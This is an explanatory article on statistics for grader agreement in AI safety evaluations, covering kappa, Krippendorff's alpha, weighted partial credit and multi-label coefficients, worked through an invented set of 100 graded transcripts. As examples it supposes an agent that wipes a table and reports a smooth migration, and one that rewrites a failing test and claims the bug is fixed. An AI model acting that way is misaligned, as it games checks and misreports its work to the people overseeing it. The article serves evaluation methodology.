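# Grading AI safety evaluations by category agreement rather than exact label agreement

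## What does it mean to agree on the category but not the label?

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for behaviour that its developers or users would not want, such as lying to a user or going beyond the limits of a task. A program can score some of these tests, for instance by checking whether a file still exists. Others need a grader, a person or AI model that reads the transcript (the record of what the tested model wrote and did) and names what went wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists safety among the tasks where human annotators or AI judges have to assess the output, and adds that these assessors disagree. Graders choose from a taxonomy, a set of specific labels arranged under broader categories. To find out how far they can trust the labels, evaluators give the same transcripts to two or more graders and report how often the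 graders agree. That figure depends on whether the evaluators count different labels from the same category as agreement.

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. Halfway through, it wipes a table by mistake and rebuilds it from an old backup. It then reports that the move went smoothly. Grader A chooses the label "false statement", because the move did not go smoothly. Grader B chooses "concealed action", because the agent left the wipe and the rebuild out of its report. Both labels are reasonable, and both belong to the category "deception".

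Exact agreement means that two graders chose the same label. Category agreement means that they chose labels in the same category, whether or not the labels match. The database transcript therefore scores 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. An evaluator who finds both scores too coarse can award partial credit between 0 and 1. The right rule depends on the evaluation's purpose. The graders' disagreement doesn't affect an evaluator who only wants to count deceptive transcripts, but it might matter a lot to an engineer who wants to know what to fix. Category agreement can never be lower than exact agreement on the same data, because graders who choose the same label have also chosen the same category.

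### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently graders label the same cases. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter distinguishes reliability from accuracy with the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it perfectly reliable but always wrong.

Evaluators usually measure graders' accuracy against a reference label, which they treat as correct, perhaps because a panel of experts settled on it or because the evaluators built the scenario and know what they planted. Suppose the reference label for the database transcript is "concealed action". Then grader B has the right label and grader A has the wrong one, though both have the right category. If both had chosen "false statement", they would have agreed exactly, but their label accuracy on this transcript would have been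 zero.

Disagreement between two graders puts a loose upper limit on their average accuracy, because when they choose different labels, at most one of them can match a single reference label. If they differ on 41 transcripts out of 100, their average accuracy can't exceed 79.5%, which they reach only if both are right on the other 59 and one is right on each of the 41. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both graders can choose the same wrong label.

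High agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid, meaning that they measure what they should. Suppose that, under a grading guide, every untrue sentence counts as a "false statement", including honest mistakes. Two careful graders following the guide would agree nearly all the time, and they would also match the reference labels if those were written using the same guide. Yet the evaluation's count of "deception" would be full of ordinary errors. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey that is still a standard reference, Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity but warn that it can't ensure it, since two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, adds that low agreement may come from ambiguous cases rather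 than from mistakes by the graders.

Agreement also means little unless the graders worked separately. Artstein and Poesio cite the content analysis scholar Klaus Krippendorff, who requires three or more graders to work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. If graders discuss the hard cases and settle them by majority vote, their data can't be used to measure reproducibility. Long-term collaborators are also a problem, since they may agree because they know the study's purpose, not because they followed the instructions. James notes that AI models are often more internally consistent than people but risk systematic biases, so two graders built on the same model could agree very well for reasons that have little to do with the transcripts.

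### One hundred graded transcripts

In this invented example, graders A and B each read the same 100 transcripts, all of which contain some misbehaviour, and give each transcript one of four labels. L1 (false statement) and L2 (concealed action) belong to the category Deception. L3 (exploiting the scorer, which means gaming the test's scoring instead of doing the task) and L4 (exceeding authorised scope) belong to the category Rule-breaking. Each cell shows the number of transcripts that received that pair of labels.

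| Grader A ↓ / Grader B → | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 false statement | 18 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| L2 concealed action | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| L3 exploiting the scorer | 1 | 1 | 16 | 7 | 25 |
| L4 exceeding authorised scope | 1 | 1 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Total for B | 28 | 22 | 26 | 24 | 100 |

A and B agreed exactly on the transcripts along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which total 18 + 10 + 16 + 15 = 59, or 59%. The database transcript is one of the 10 in the first row and second column, where A chose "false statement" and B chose "concealed action".

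Category agreement counts every transcript in the top-left two-by-two block, where both graders chose some kind of deception (18 + 10 + 8 + 10 = 46), and in the bottom-right block, where both chose some kind of rule-breaking (16 + 7 + 8 + 15 = 46). That makes 92%. The graders chose different labels for 41 transcripts, but for 33 of those, both labels were in the same category. Counting those 33 as agreements makes the same grades look excellent instead of mediocre.

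### Chance agreement and kappa

Some of the gap between 59% agreement on exact labels and 92% agreement on categories comes from chance rather than better grading, because graders agree by luck more often when they have fewer options. In the simplest case Artstein and Poesio describe, two graders who pick at random, using every option equally often, will agree on half the cases if there are two options and on a third if there are three. With four options, they will agree on a quarter.

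The usual remedy is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that this difference could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's method calculates chance agreement as if each grader used each label at their usual rate but assigned labels without regard to the transcripts. Grader A uses L1 on 30% of transcripts and grader B uses it on 28%. If their choices were independent, both would choose L1 for 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 of transcripts, or 8.4%. The products for the other labels are 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 for L2, 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065 for L3 and 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.060 for L4. Chance agreement is the sum of the four products, 0.253.

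The graders beat chance by 0.59 − 0.253 = 0.337. Perfect graders would have beaten it by 1 − 0.253 = 0.747. Dividing the first by the second gives a kappa of 0.45, which means the graders achieved 45% of the agreement available beyond chance, even though they agreed on 59% of the transcripts. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the graders agreed less often than chance predicts.

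Each grader puts 50 transcripts in the Deception category and 50 in Rule-breaking, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Their actual agreement is 0.92, which is 0.42 above chance out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

Correcting for chance slightly widens the gap between the two rules, from 33 percentage points (59% against 92%) to 0.39 on the kappa scale (0.45 against 0.84), even though it removes the advantage that category agreement gets from chance. This is because the graders put only 8 transcripts in different categories (the corners of the table), where chance would have produced 50. They therefore still look very good at telling deception from rule-breaking after the correction, but the 0.84 doesn't show how weakly they agree on labels within a category.

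The correction for chance agreement depends on how we assume a grader would label at random, and other coefficients make different assumptions. An older one called S assumes that a random grader would use every label equally often. Artstein and Poesio point out that anyone can therefore raise S by adding labels to the taxonomy that no grader will ever use. A related coefficient, Scott's pi, assumes that every grader would use each label at the average rate across graders. The choice of coefficient hardly matters for the 100 transcripts, where all three round to 0.45, because the two graders use the labels at similar rates and the four labels are about equally common.

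### More than two graders

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two graders, and evaluators often have more. In 1971, *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* by Fleiss extended the idea to any fixed number of graders per case, who need not be the same people from one case to the next. Each case's score is the proportion of pairs of graders who agree. If a third grader reads the database transcript and chooses "false statement", only one of the three pairs (A and the third grader) agrees on the label, so the transcript scores 1/3 for exact agreement. All three pairs agree on the category, so it scores 1 for category agreement. The average of these scores over the transcripts is the observed agreement. For chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools all the graders' choices, calculates the proportion that each label makes up, and adds the squares of those proportions. Artstein and Poesio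 observe that this makes it a generalisation of Scott's pi, not of Cohen's kappa, and that the mix-up has confused the literature ever since. They also think pooling is right for the most common practical situation, in which several graders label a small sample and then one grader apiece labels everything else. The aim there is to learn whether the procedure would work with other graders, so the definition of chance shouldn't depend on the habits of the particular people in the sample.

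Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa can be written the same way, as 1 − 0.41/0.747 on the 100 transcripts. Alpha counts labels differently, using the pairs of labels each case actually received and scaling them so that every label counts once however many graders read the case. A label with no partner is dropped. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers label twelve cases, and 7 of the 48 possible values are missing. One case has only a single value, which he ignores, and alpha for the rest is 0.743. The chance term also pools all graders, as in Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size. When every disagreement counts the same, alpha and kappa are nearly identical. On the 100 transcripts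 alpha is 0.454 and kappa is 0.451. That difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means James overstates the case in calling alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two graders label everything. The more important difference is that alpha lets the evaluator decide how much each kind of disagreement counts, which allows partial credit.

### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when graders agree on nearly everything. Suppose two graders mark only whether deception is present in a different run of 100 transcripts, and it rarely is. Both flag the same 2 transcripts, each flags 3 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 92. They agree on 94% of the transcripts. But each grader passes 95% of them, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

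Some researchers call this a paradox, and *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) describes a dispute about it. Kilem Gwet, who has proposed a rival coefficient, objects that the chance term treats every rating as if graders had made it at random, which nobody believes. Helena Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the cases are almost all alike.

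Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa, and their argument is persuasive. A grader who passed every transcript unread would agree with either of these two graders on 95% of the run, which is more than they agree with each other. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes from the University of York, gives an example of two pairs of observers, each with 80% agreement. Kappa is 0.37 for the pair in which both observers sometimes answer "yes", and 0 for the pair in which one observer always answers "no". When a label is rare, kappa mostly reflects whether graders agree on that label. In the run with little deception, one grader flagged 5 transcripts and the other agreed on 2 of them, or 40%, which is close to the kappa for that run.

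Kappa depends on the mix of cases being graded. The University of York notes use a simple model with two options, in which graders are right equally often whatever the true answer is. In this model, kappa is highest when the cases split evenly, as the 100 transcripts do between Deception and Rule-breaking. If nine in ten transcripts were deceptive, the model gives a kappa of 0.65 instead of 0.84 for the same graders and the same 92% agreement. An evaluator who adds many examples of rare misbehaviour to a test set should therefore expect a higher kappa there than in ordinary use.

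### How high is high enough?

People who report a kappa tend to describe it with an adjective, mostly taken from the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The scale labels agreement "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. On this scale, grader A and grader B show moderate agreement about labels and almost perfect agreement about categories. Landis and Koch did not derive the cut-offs, which they called "clearly arbitrary". They wanted benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Later users have changed the wording. In the University of York notes, for example, "substantial" becomes "good" and "almost perfect" becomes "very good".

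Content analysts use a stricter convention, also from Krippendorff, which treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as fit only for tentative conclusions. By that standard, the "moderate" 0.45 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard", and they conclude that choosing an adequate level for a given purpose is still "little more than a black art".

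The bands are also more precise than a sample of 100 transcripts justifies. Using the standard-error formula in the University of York notes, the 95% confidence interval for the exact kappa is about 0.32 to 0.58, which includes both "fair" and "moderate" values. The interval for the category kappa is about 0.73 to 0.95, which extends from the middle of "substantial" nearly to the top of the scale.

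## How is partial credit for a near miss calculated?

The database transcript scores 0 under exact agreement and 1 under category agreement. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) extends Cohen's 1960 kappa to allow scores in between. The evaluator gives every pair of labels a weight, which is the credit two graders receive when one chooses the first label and the other chooses the second. Identical labels get 1, labels with nothing in common get 0, and related labels get something in between.

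The subtitle of Cohen's paper on weighted kappa refers to "nominal scale agreement", and a nominal scale is a set of labels with no natural order. The labels in a taxonomy of misbehaviour form such a scale, so a near miss here means a different label from the same category. Many descriptions of weighted kappa, including James's, instead present it as a tool for ordered scales such as exam grades, where a near miss is a neighbouring grade.

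### Half credit on the 100 transcripts

Suppose the evaluator gives half credit whenever graders A and B choose different labels from the same category. Every transcript then falls into one of three groups.

| Labels chosen by A and B | Credit | Observed proportion | Proportion expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 1 | 0.59 | 0.253 |
| Different labels, same category | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.247 |
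| Different categories | 0 | 0.08 | 0.500 |

Weighted observed agreement is the average credit the graders earned, which is 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.755. Weighted chance agreement is the average credit they would have earned by assigning labels independently at their usual rates. Grader A uses L1 on 30% of transcripts and grader B uses L2 on 22%, so the L1/L2 near miss would occur by chance on 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.066 of transcripts. The other three near misses have chance rates of 0.056, 0.060 and 0.065, and the four total 0.247. Weighted chance agreement is therefore 0.253 + 0.5 × 0.247 = 0.3765.

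Putting these two figures into the ordinary kappa formula gives weighted kappa, which is (0.755 − 0.3765) / (1 − 0.3765) = 0.61.

When near misses earn half credit, chance agreement must include that credit too, because graders also get near misses by luck. Adding the half credit only to the observed agreement and leaving chance agreement at 0.253 gives (0.755 − 0.253) / (1 − 0.253) = 0.67, which is too high. Two graders who ignored the transcripts and guessed at these rates would earn an average credit of 0.3765. Their kappa should be 0, but the mistaken formula gives 0.17. If near misses earned full credit, the same mistake would raise the guessers' kappa to 0.33 and give the real graders 0.89 instead of 0.84.

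### From exact kappa to category kappa

Weighted kappa with equal credit inside each category turns out to be a weighted average of the exact kappa (0.45) and the category kappa (0.84). To see why, call the credit for a near miss c. A transcript on which the graders chose the same label counts towards both exact and category agreement, while a near miss counts only towards category agreement. So the average credit is

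weighted observed agreement = (1 − c) × exact agreement + c × category agreement

and weighted chance agreement splits in the same way. The definition of kappa also implies that observed agreement minus chance agreement equals kappa times (1 − chance agreement). Putting these together gives

weighted kappa = [(1 − c) × 0.747 × exact kappa + c × 0.50 × category kappa] / [(1 − c) × 0.747 + c × 0.50]

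where 0.747 and 0.50 are the amounts by which perfect graders would beat chance on labels and on categories. With half credit, exact kappa gets a weight of 0.3735 and category kappa gets 0.25. As shares of their total, these are 59.9% and 40.1%, and 0.599 × 0.451 + 0.401 × 0.84 = 0.607, the same 0.61 as before.

Half credit therefore gives a result closer to the exact kappa than to the category kappa. Chance agreement is lower on labels than on categories, so the range between chance and perfect agreement is wider for labels, and the exact kappa gets more than half the weight. A result halfway between the two kappas, 0.65, requires a credit of about 0.6.

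| Credit for a near miss | Weighted observed agreement | Weighted chance agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact agreement) | 0.590 | 0.253 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.377 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.838 | 0.438 | 0.71 |
| 1 (category agreement) | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.84 |

Exact and category agreement differ only in how much credit they give a near miss: exact agreement gives none, and category agreement gives full credit. If an evaluator publishes both kappas and both chance agreements, readers can calculate the coefficient for any amount of credit. More credit raises the coefficient here because category kappa is higher than exact kappa, but would reduce it in data where category kappa was lower.

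*Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* (Warrens, 2013) gives an earlier example of this kind of average, for three ordered labels with half credit for neighbouring labels. The weighted kappa is an average of two simpler kappas, one calculated after merging the top two labels and the other after merging the bottom two. Each is again weighted by the amount by which perfect graders would beat chance. In one psychiatric table in the paper, the two simpler kappas are 0.596 and 0.222, and the weighted kappa is 0.492.

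### Partial credit in Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, so it uses a distance between labels instead of the credit used in weighted kappa. The distance is 1 minus the credit, so it is 0 for identical labels, 0.5 for a near miss and 1 for labels in different categories. Observed disagreement on the 100 transcripts is the average distance between the two graders' labels, which is 0.5 × 0.33 + 1 × 0.08 = 0.245.

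Alpha's expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from both graders' 200 pooled labels (58 of L1, 42 of L2, 51 of L3 and 49 of L4). That distance is 0.6265, so alpha is 1 − 0.245/0.6265 = 0.609. Weighted kappa, written the same way, is 1 − 0.245/0.6235 = 0.607. Artstein and Poesio find an even smaller difference in an example with 100 dialogue utterances. They treat "check" as halfway between "statement" and "request for information", and get 0.8156 for alpha and 0.8163 for weighted kappa.

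The averaging result also holds for alpha, which rises from 0.454 to 0.841 as the credit increases from 0 to 1. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) gives formulas that apply the same weights to Fleiss' kappa and S. Both are 0.61 on the 100 transcripts.

Alpha is still more practical with more than two graders, because weighted kappa compares only two graders at a time. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), which compares AI graders with human experts, calculates weighted kappa for each pair of evaluators and then summarises the results.

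Alpha can be calculated with any distance between labels that is zero when the labels are identical. Artstein and Poesio call alpha "indispensable" when some labels are closer together than others, and they give hierarchical taxonomies as an example. They also warn that the choice of weights affects the result.

### Ways to set the credit

The simplest rule gives the same credit to every near miss within a category. The evaluator has only one number to choose and defend, and the averaging result applies. But the rule treats all pairs of labels within a category as equally similar and gives no credit for similarities between categories.

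Experts can instead judge each pair of labels, as psychiatric researchers did for diagnoses in 1967. They might decide that "false statement" and "concealed action" deserve a credit of 0.7, since a misleading report often involves both, while "exploiting the scorer" and "exceeding authorised scope" deserve only 0.3. Weighted kappa for the 100 transcripts would then be 0.62, or 0.60 if the two credits were swapped, so in this data the average credit matters more than how the experts distribute it. The experts could also give some credit to a pair from different categories, such as "concealed action" and "exploiting the scorer", if agents often hide what they did to the scoring program. The result would no longer be an average of exact and category kappa. The number of pairs to judge also grows quickly, from six with four labels to 190 with twenty.

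Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, work through a 200-case example in which each pair of labels has its own weight. The counts are the same as in the psychiatric table that Warrens analyses, where the three labels are psychotic, neurotic and personality disorder. With those labels, confusing psychotic with neurotic gets no credit, confusing psychotic with personality disorder gets 0.44, and confusing neurotic with personality disorder gets 0.67. Weighted kappa is 0.508, compared with 0.429 without partial credit.

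A third method derives the credit from the taxonomy's tree. The path from one deception label to the other has two steps, up to the category and back down. The path to a rule-breaking label has four, because it goes through the top of the tree. If distance is proportional to the number of steps, a near miss is half as far as a complete miss and earns half credit. But an evaluator could just as well square the distances, as people often do with ordered grades. The near miss would then earn 0.75, and weighted kappa would rise from 0.61 to 0.71.

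Another method, which Artstein and Poesio suggest for dictionary senses, pairs each label with its broader group and measures how much the two resulting sets overlap. Two different deception labels share one member ("deception") and differ in the other. Their distance for this case is 2/3, which gives a credit of 1/3 and a weighted kappa of 0.55. They also describe the Dice measure of overlap, which gives half credit. With the tree, the evaluator doesn't have to judge individual pairs of labels, but the credit still depends on which overlap measure is used.

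The weights built into statistical software can be worse than any of these, because they usually assume ordered labels. Quadratic weights, which *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* uses, deduct credit in proportion to the square of the distance between two grades, which makes sense for exams. On a scale from 1 to 4, neighbouring grades earn 0.89, grades two apart earn 0.56 and the two extremes earn nothing. If an evaluator applied these weights to L1 to L4 as if the labels were grades, the 100 transcripts would score 0.74. If the taxonomy listed the labels in the order L1, L3, L2, L4, the same transcripts would score 0.41.

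### Are the weights arbitrary?

The obvious objection to partial credit is that the evaluator chooses the amount arbitrarily. An evaluator who wants a better result can raise the credit from 0.45 to 0.5, which raises agreement on the 100 transcripts from 0.59 to 0.61 and moves it from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

Published examples show much larger effects. Warrens calculates seven kappas with different weights for the psychiatric table and gets values from 0.22 to 0.60. Artstein and Poesio had annotators mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word like "that" referred to. Alpha ranged from 0.122 to 0.998, depending on how they measured partial agreement.

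These ranges overstate how far an evaluator could move the score on a fixed question, because some of the values measure different things. The 0.22 and 0.60 in the psychiatric table come from weights that merge two of the three labels, so they measure how well graders could pick out personality disorder and psychosis, respectively. The four sets of weights that keep all three labels separate give values from 0.43 to 0.57. In the dialogue study, the 0.998 measured agreement on where a passage began within the whole dialogue, and any two passages marked for the same word were bound to be close on that scale. The 0.122 measured agreement on where the passage ended relative to the word. When Artstein and Poesio compared only the words in the marked passages, three distance measures gave values of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. That difference is still large enough to matter, and Warrens, like Artstein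 and Poesio, concludes that the usual bands for interpreting kappa can't be applied to every set of weights.

Defenders of partial credit can reply that exact agreement also uses weights, since it gives every disagreement a weight of zero. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a chapter in Gwet's handbook, criticises ordinary kappa for treating every disagreement as total. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studies how consistent AI judges are with themselves, also notes that the standard distance for unordered labels counts mild and gross errors the same. An evaluator who reports only exact agreement assumes that confusing "false statement" with "concealed action" is as bad as confusing it with "exceeding authorised scope". An evaluator who reports only category agreement assumes that the first confusion doesn't matter. Neither assumption is obviously more reasonable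 than half credit.

Exact agreement isn't neutral, since it gives a near miss no credit, but that is no reason to choose a credit of 0.5 over 0.4. Fleiss and colleagues recommend weighted kappa when the relative seriousness of the disagreements "can be specified", and for many taxonomies of AI behaviour nobody has specified it. With a credit of 0, each transcript is scored on whether the graders chose the same label, and with a credit of 1, on whether they chose the same category. Half credit doesn't correspond to any such simple question, which makes a weighted kappa harder to explain and to compare across studies.

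Partial credit is still useful if the evaluator has a reason for the amount, such as the practical consequences of confusing two labels, and chooses it before seeing the results. The University of York's *Question 2*, a teaching page on weighted kappa, also advises researchers to choose the weights in advance. Publishing the exact and category kappas alongside the weighted one removes most of the remaining room for manipulation, at least when every near miss earns the same credit, because readers can then see the full range of scores that different amounts of credit could produce.

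### The standard error

Weighted kappa also has a margin of error, since another 100 transcripts would give a somewhat different result. Cohen's papers included formulas for the standard error, but Fleiss and colleagues showed that these rested on contradictory assumptions and usually made the error look too large. Their corrected formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

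variance = [M − (Po × Pe − 2 × Pe + Po)²] / [N × (1 − Pe)⁴]

Here Po is weighted observed agreement, Pe is weighted chance agreement and N is the number of transcripts. M is the average, over all the transcripts, of

[credit × (1 − Pe) − (a + b) × (1 − Po)]²

where a is the average credit that grader A's label would earn against grader B's usual mix of labels, and b is the average credit that B's label would earn against A's usual mix. For the database transcript, A chose L1. B uses L1 on 28% of transcripts and L2 on 22%, so a is 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39. B chose L2, and the same calculation with A's rates makes b 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35. The transcript earned half credit, so its contribution is (0.5 × 0.6235 − 0.74 × 0.245)² = 0.017.

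The average over all 100 transcripts, M, is 0.1215. The variance is 0.0026 and the standard error is 0.051, so the 95% confidence interval for weighted kappa is about 0.51 to 0.71. In the example with 200 cases, the correction reduces the standard error from about 0.060 to 0.057, so the old formula gave intervals that were slightly too wide.

The formula is an approximation for large samples. *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* (Cicchetti and Fleiss, 1977) tested how large the samples need to be by simulating thousands of tables in which two raters assigned grades independently. The approximation worked well once the number of cases reached about twice the square of the number of grades, which is only about 32 transcripts for four labels. But the simulations used ordered scales and raters who agreed only by chance, so they support using the formula to test whether agreement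 is better than chance. They are weaker evidence that the interval around 0.61 is accurate.

The interval leaves out two other sources of uncertainty. It treats the credit as fixed, although moving the credit from 0 to 1 changes the coefficient by 0.39, nearly twice the width of the interval. It also applies only to graders A and B. Klein, following Gwet, points out that graders are usually a sample from a larger group too, and describes how to estimate the extra variance when there are at least three graders, by leaving out one at a time and recalculating the coefficient.

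## What if a taxonomy has several levels or a case has several labels?

The calculations so far assume that each grader chooses exactly one label and that the taxonomy has a single layer of categories above the labels. Both assumptions often fail. An evaluator might split "concealed action" into "concealed an error" and "concealed a forbidden step", which gives the taxonomy a third level. A transcript can also contain two kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose an agent can't fix a bug, so it rewrites the failing test to pass every time and tells the user that the bug is fixed. Grader A records "false statement" and "exploiting the scorer", or {L1, L3} for short. Grader B misses the rewritten test and records only {L1}.

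When a case has several labels, comparing the two sets of labels directly is easier than treating every combination as its own label and then using weighted kappa. Four labels make 15 combinations, and twenty make more than a million.

### Overlap between sets of labels

Psychiatrists faced this problem early, because a patient can have several disorders at once. In 1981, Juan Mezzich and colleagues proposed proportional overlap, which is the number of labels that both graders chose divided by the number that either of them chose. If one grader chooses {L1, L3} and the other chooses {L1}, they share one of two labels, so the case scores 0.5 before any correction for chance. With more than two graders, the score for a case is the average over all pairs of graders, as in Fleiss' kappa.

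Moons and Vandervieren reprint data from Mezzich's study, in which 30 child psychiatrists each diagnosed three cases and could give up to three of 20 broad diagnoses for each. Four of them saw the first case. All four diagnosed mental retardation (the manual's term at the time). Three also diagnosed attention deficit disorder, and one of those three added a further disorder. The fourth added a reactive disorder instead. The overlap between two psychiatrists' diagnoses ranges from 0.25 to 1 and averages 0.54.

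Chance agreement is the average overlap between every pair of label sets in the data, including pairs from different cases. The usual kappa formula then combines it with observed agreement. When every case has the same number of graders, this is the same calculation as Krippendorff's alpha with a distance of 1 minus the overlap. On the original 100 transcripts, where every set contains one label, the result is therefore 0.45.

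Now suppose grader A adds L3 to ten of the 18 transcripts that both graders labelled L1. Observed overlap falls from 0.59 to 0.54, chance agreement stays at about 0.25, and the coefficient drops to 0.39. The drop doesn't show which grader is wrong. Grader A may have found ten cases of cheating that grader B missed, or may be seeing cheating where there is none.

Proportional overlap ignores the tree. It scores both {L1, L3} and {L1, L2} as 0.5 against {L1}, although L2 is in the same category as L1 and L3 is not. It is also undefined when both graders choose no labels, because it then divides zero by zero. Moons and Vandervieren had this problem with an exam question where two of three teachers ticked no boxes for one student. Those two teachers agreed, but the method had to leave that student out of the observed agreement. A safety evaluation in which most transcripts are clean would have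 the same problem on most of its data. An explicit label for "no misbehaviour" easily fixes this, and the psychiatrists had an equivalent, "no diagnosis".

### Ranked labels

Proportional overlap also gives a grader's main finding the same weight as a minor one. Helena Kraemer's 1980 version lets graders rank their labels. The first label gets rank 1, the second gets rank 2, and so on, and each label the grader didn't choose gets the average of the remaining ranks. The score for a pair of graders is the Spearman correlation between their lists of ranks.

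If grader A lists L1 first and L3 second, A's ranks for L1 to L4 are 1, 3.5, 2 and 3.5. Grader B chose only L1, so B's ranks are 1, 3, 3 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.82. If grader A thinks the cheating is the main problem and lists L3 first, the correlation falls to 0.27. Proportional overlap is 0.5 in both cases. The correction for chance again compares every pair of lists in the data.

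Ranking a transcript's labels is useful if the evaluation reports a "primary" failure for each transcript. Otherwise, graders have to rank problems unnecessarily, and their disagreements about the order lower the score. Kraemer's coefficient doesn't account for the levels of a taxonomy either.

### A yes/no question for every label

Moons and Vandervieren's kappa (preprint 2023, published 2025) can be used when a case has several labels and the labels form a tree. It treats each label as a separate yes/no question. Two graders agree about a label if both chose it or neither did.

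Take L1 on the original 100 transcripts. Both graders chose it 18 times and neither did 60 times, so observed agreement is 0.78. L1 makes up 58 of the 200 choices, or 29%, so chance agreement is 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.588. That gives "false statement" a kappa of its own, 0.47. The same steps give 0.34 for "concealed action", 0.50 for "exploiting the scorer" and 0.49 for "exceeding authorised scope". The overall kappa is not the average of these. It adds up the tops and bottoms of the fractions first:

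kappa = sum of (observed − chance) / sum of (1 − chance)

The result is 0.45, the same as Fleiss' kappa. Moons and Vandervieren prove that the two always match when each grader chooses exactly one label, the labels aren't arranged in a tree, and all labels count equally. If grader A adds L3 to ten transcripts as before, Moons and Vandervieren's kappa falls to 0.40, a slightly smaller drop than under proportional overlap.

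Counting a shared "no" as agreement is a choice, and Moons and Vandervieren tell users to consider whether it suits their data. Its side effects are mostly harmless. A label that nobody uses has observed and chance agreement of 1, so it adds nothing to either sum, and an evaluator can't raise the score by adding unused labels. A label that everyone always chooses, such as an "any misbehaviour" box on the 100 transcripts, adds nothing either, even though the graders agree about it perfectly. Moons and Vandervieren suggest setting chance agreement to zero for such labels if the result seems unfair. In their artificial example, which has two such labels and one that the graders dispute, this changes kappa from −0.33 to 0.73. Keeping the original calculation seems safer, because a label that never varies gives no evidence of whether graders can tell cases apart.

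On Mezzich's psychiatric data, their kappa is 0.375. Proportional overlap gives 0.27, a related method of Mezzich's based on intraclass correlation gives 0.35, and Kraemer's ranked version gives 0.38 if the first diagnosis listed is the main one. The results differ by up to about 0.1, and none of the four suggests strong agreement. The kappas for each diagnosis are more informative. They are 1.00 for mental retardation and 0.67 for pervasive developmental disorder, but only 0.20 for childhood anxiety disorders and 0.17 for reactive disorders. This example doesn't test how their kappa handles a tree, because its 20 diagnoses form a flat list.

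### Adding the tree

In a tree, a grader can choose "false statement" only after choosing "Deception". Moons and Vandervieren therefore count a grader's yes or no on a label only if that grader chose its parent. If grader A chooses "Deception" and grader B chooses "Rule-breaking", they disagree about both categories, but their method doesn't count a further disagreement on L1 or L4, because only one of the graders could choose each of those labels.

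Each label also gets a scaling factor, which is the number of times graders could choose it divided by the number of times they could choose a top-level category. Without this factor, disagreement over a rare label could lower kappa too much. If only two graders could ever choose a label, both on the same case, and they disagreed, that case would lower kappa about as much as persistent disagreement over a main category.

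On the 100 transcripts, each grader chose Deception 50 times, so L1 was an option for 100 of the 200 gradings, and the scaling factor is 0.5. Both graders chose Deception on 46 transcripts. On those, both chose L1 18 times and neither chose it 10 times, so observed agreement is (18 + 10)/46 = 0.609. L1 was 58 of the 100 Deception choices, so chance agreement is 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.513. The other rows are calculated the same way.

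| Choice | Scaling factor | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| Rule-breaking | 1 | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| L1 false statement | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.20 |
| L2 concealed action | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.20 |
| L3 exploiting the scorer | 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| L4 exceeding authorised scope | 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.35 |

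L1 and L2 have identical figures because a grader who has chosen Deception and says no to one must say yes to the other. To combine the rows, the evaluator multiplies each row's share of both sums by its scaling factor and, if some choices matter more than others, by an importance weight:

kappa = sum of [importance × scaling × (observed − chance)] / sum of [importance × scaling × (1 − chance)]

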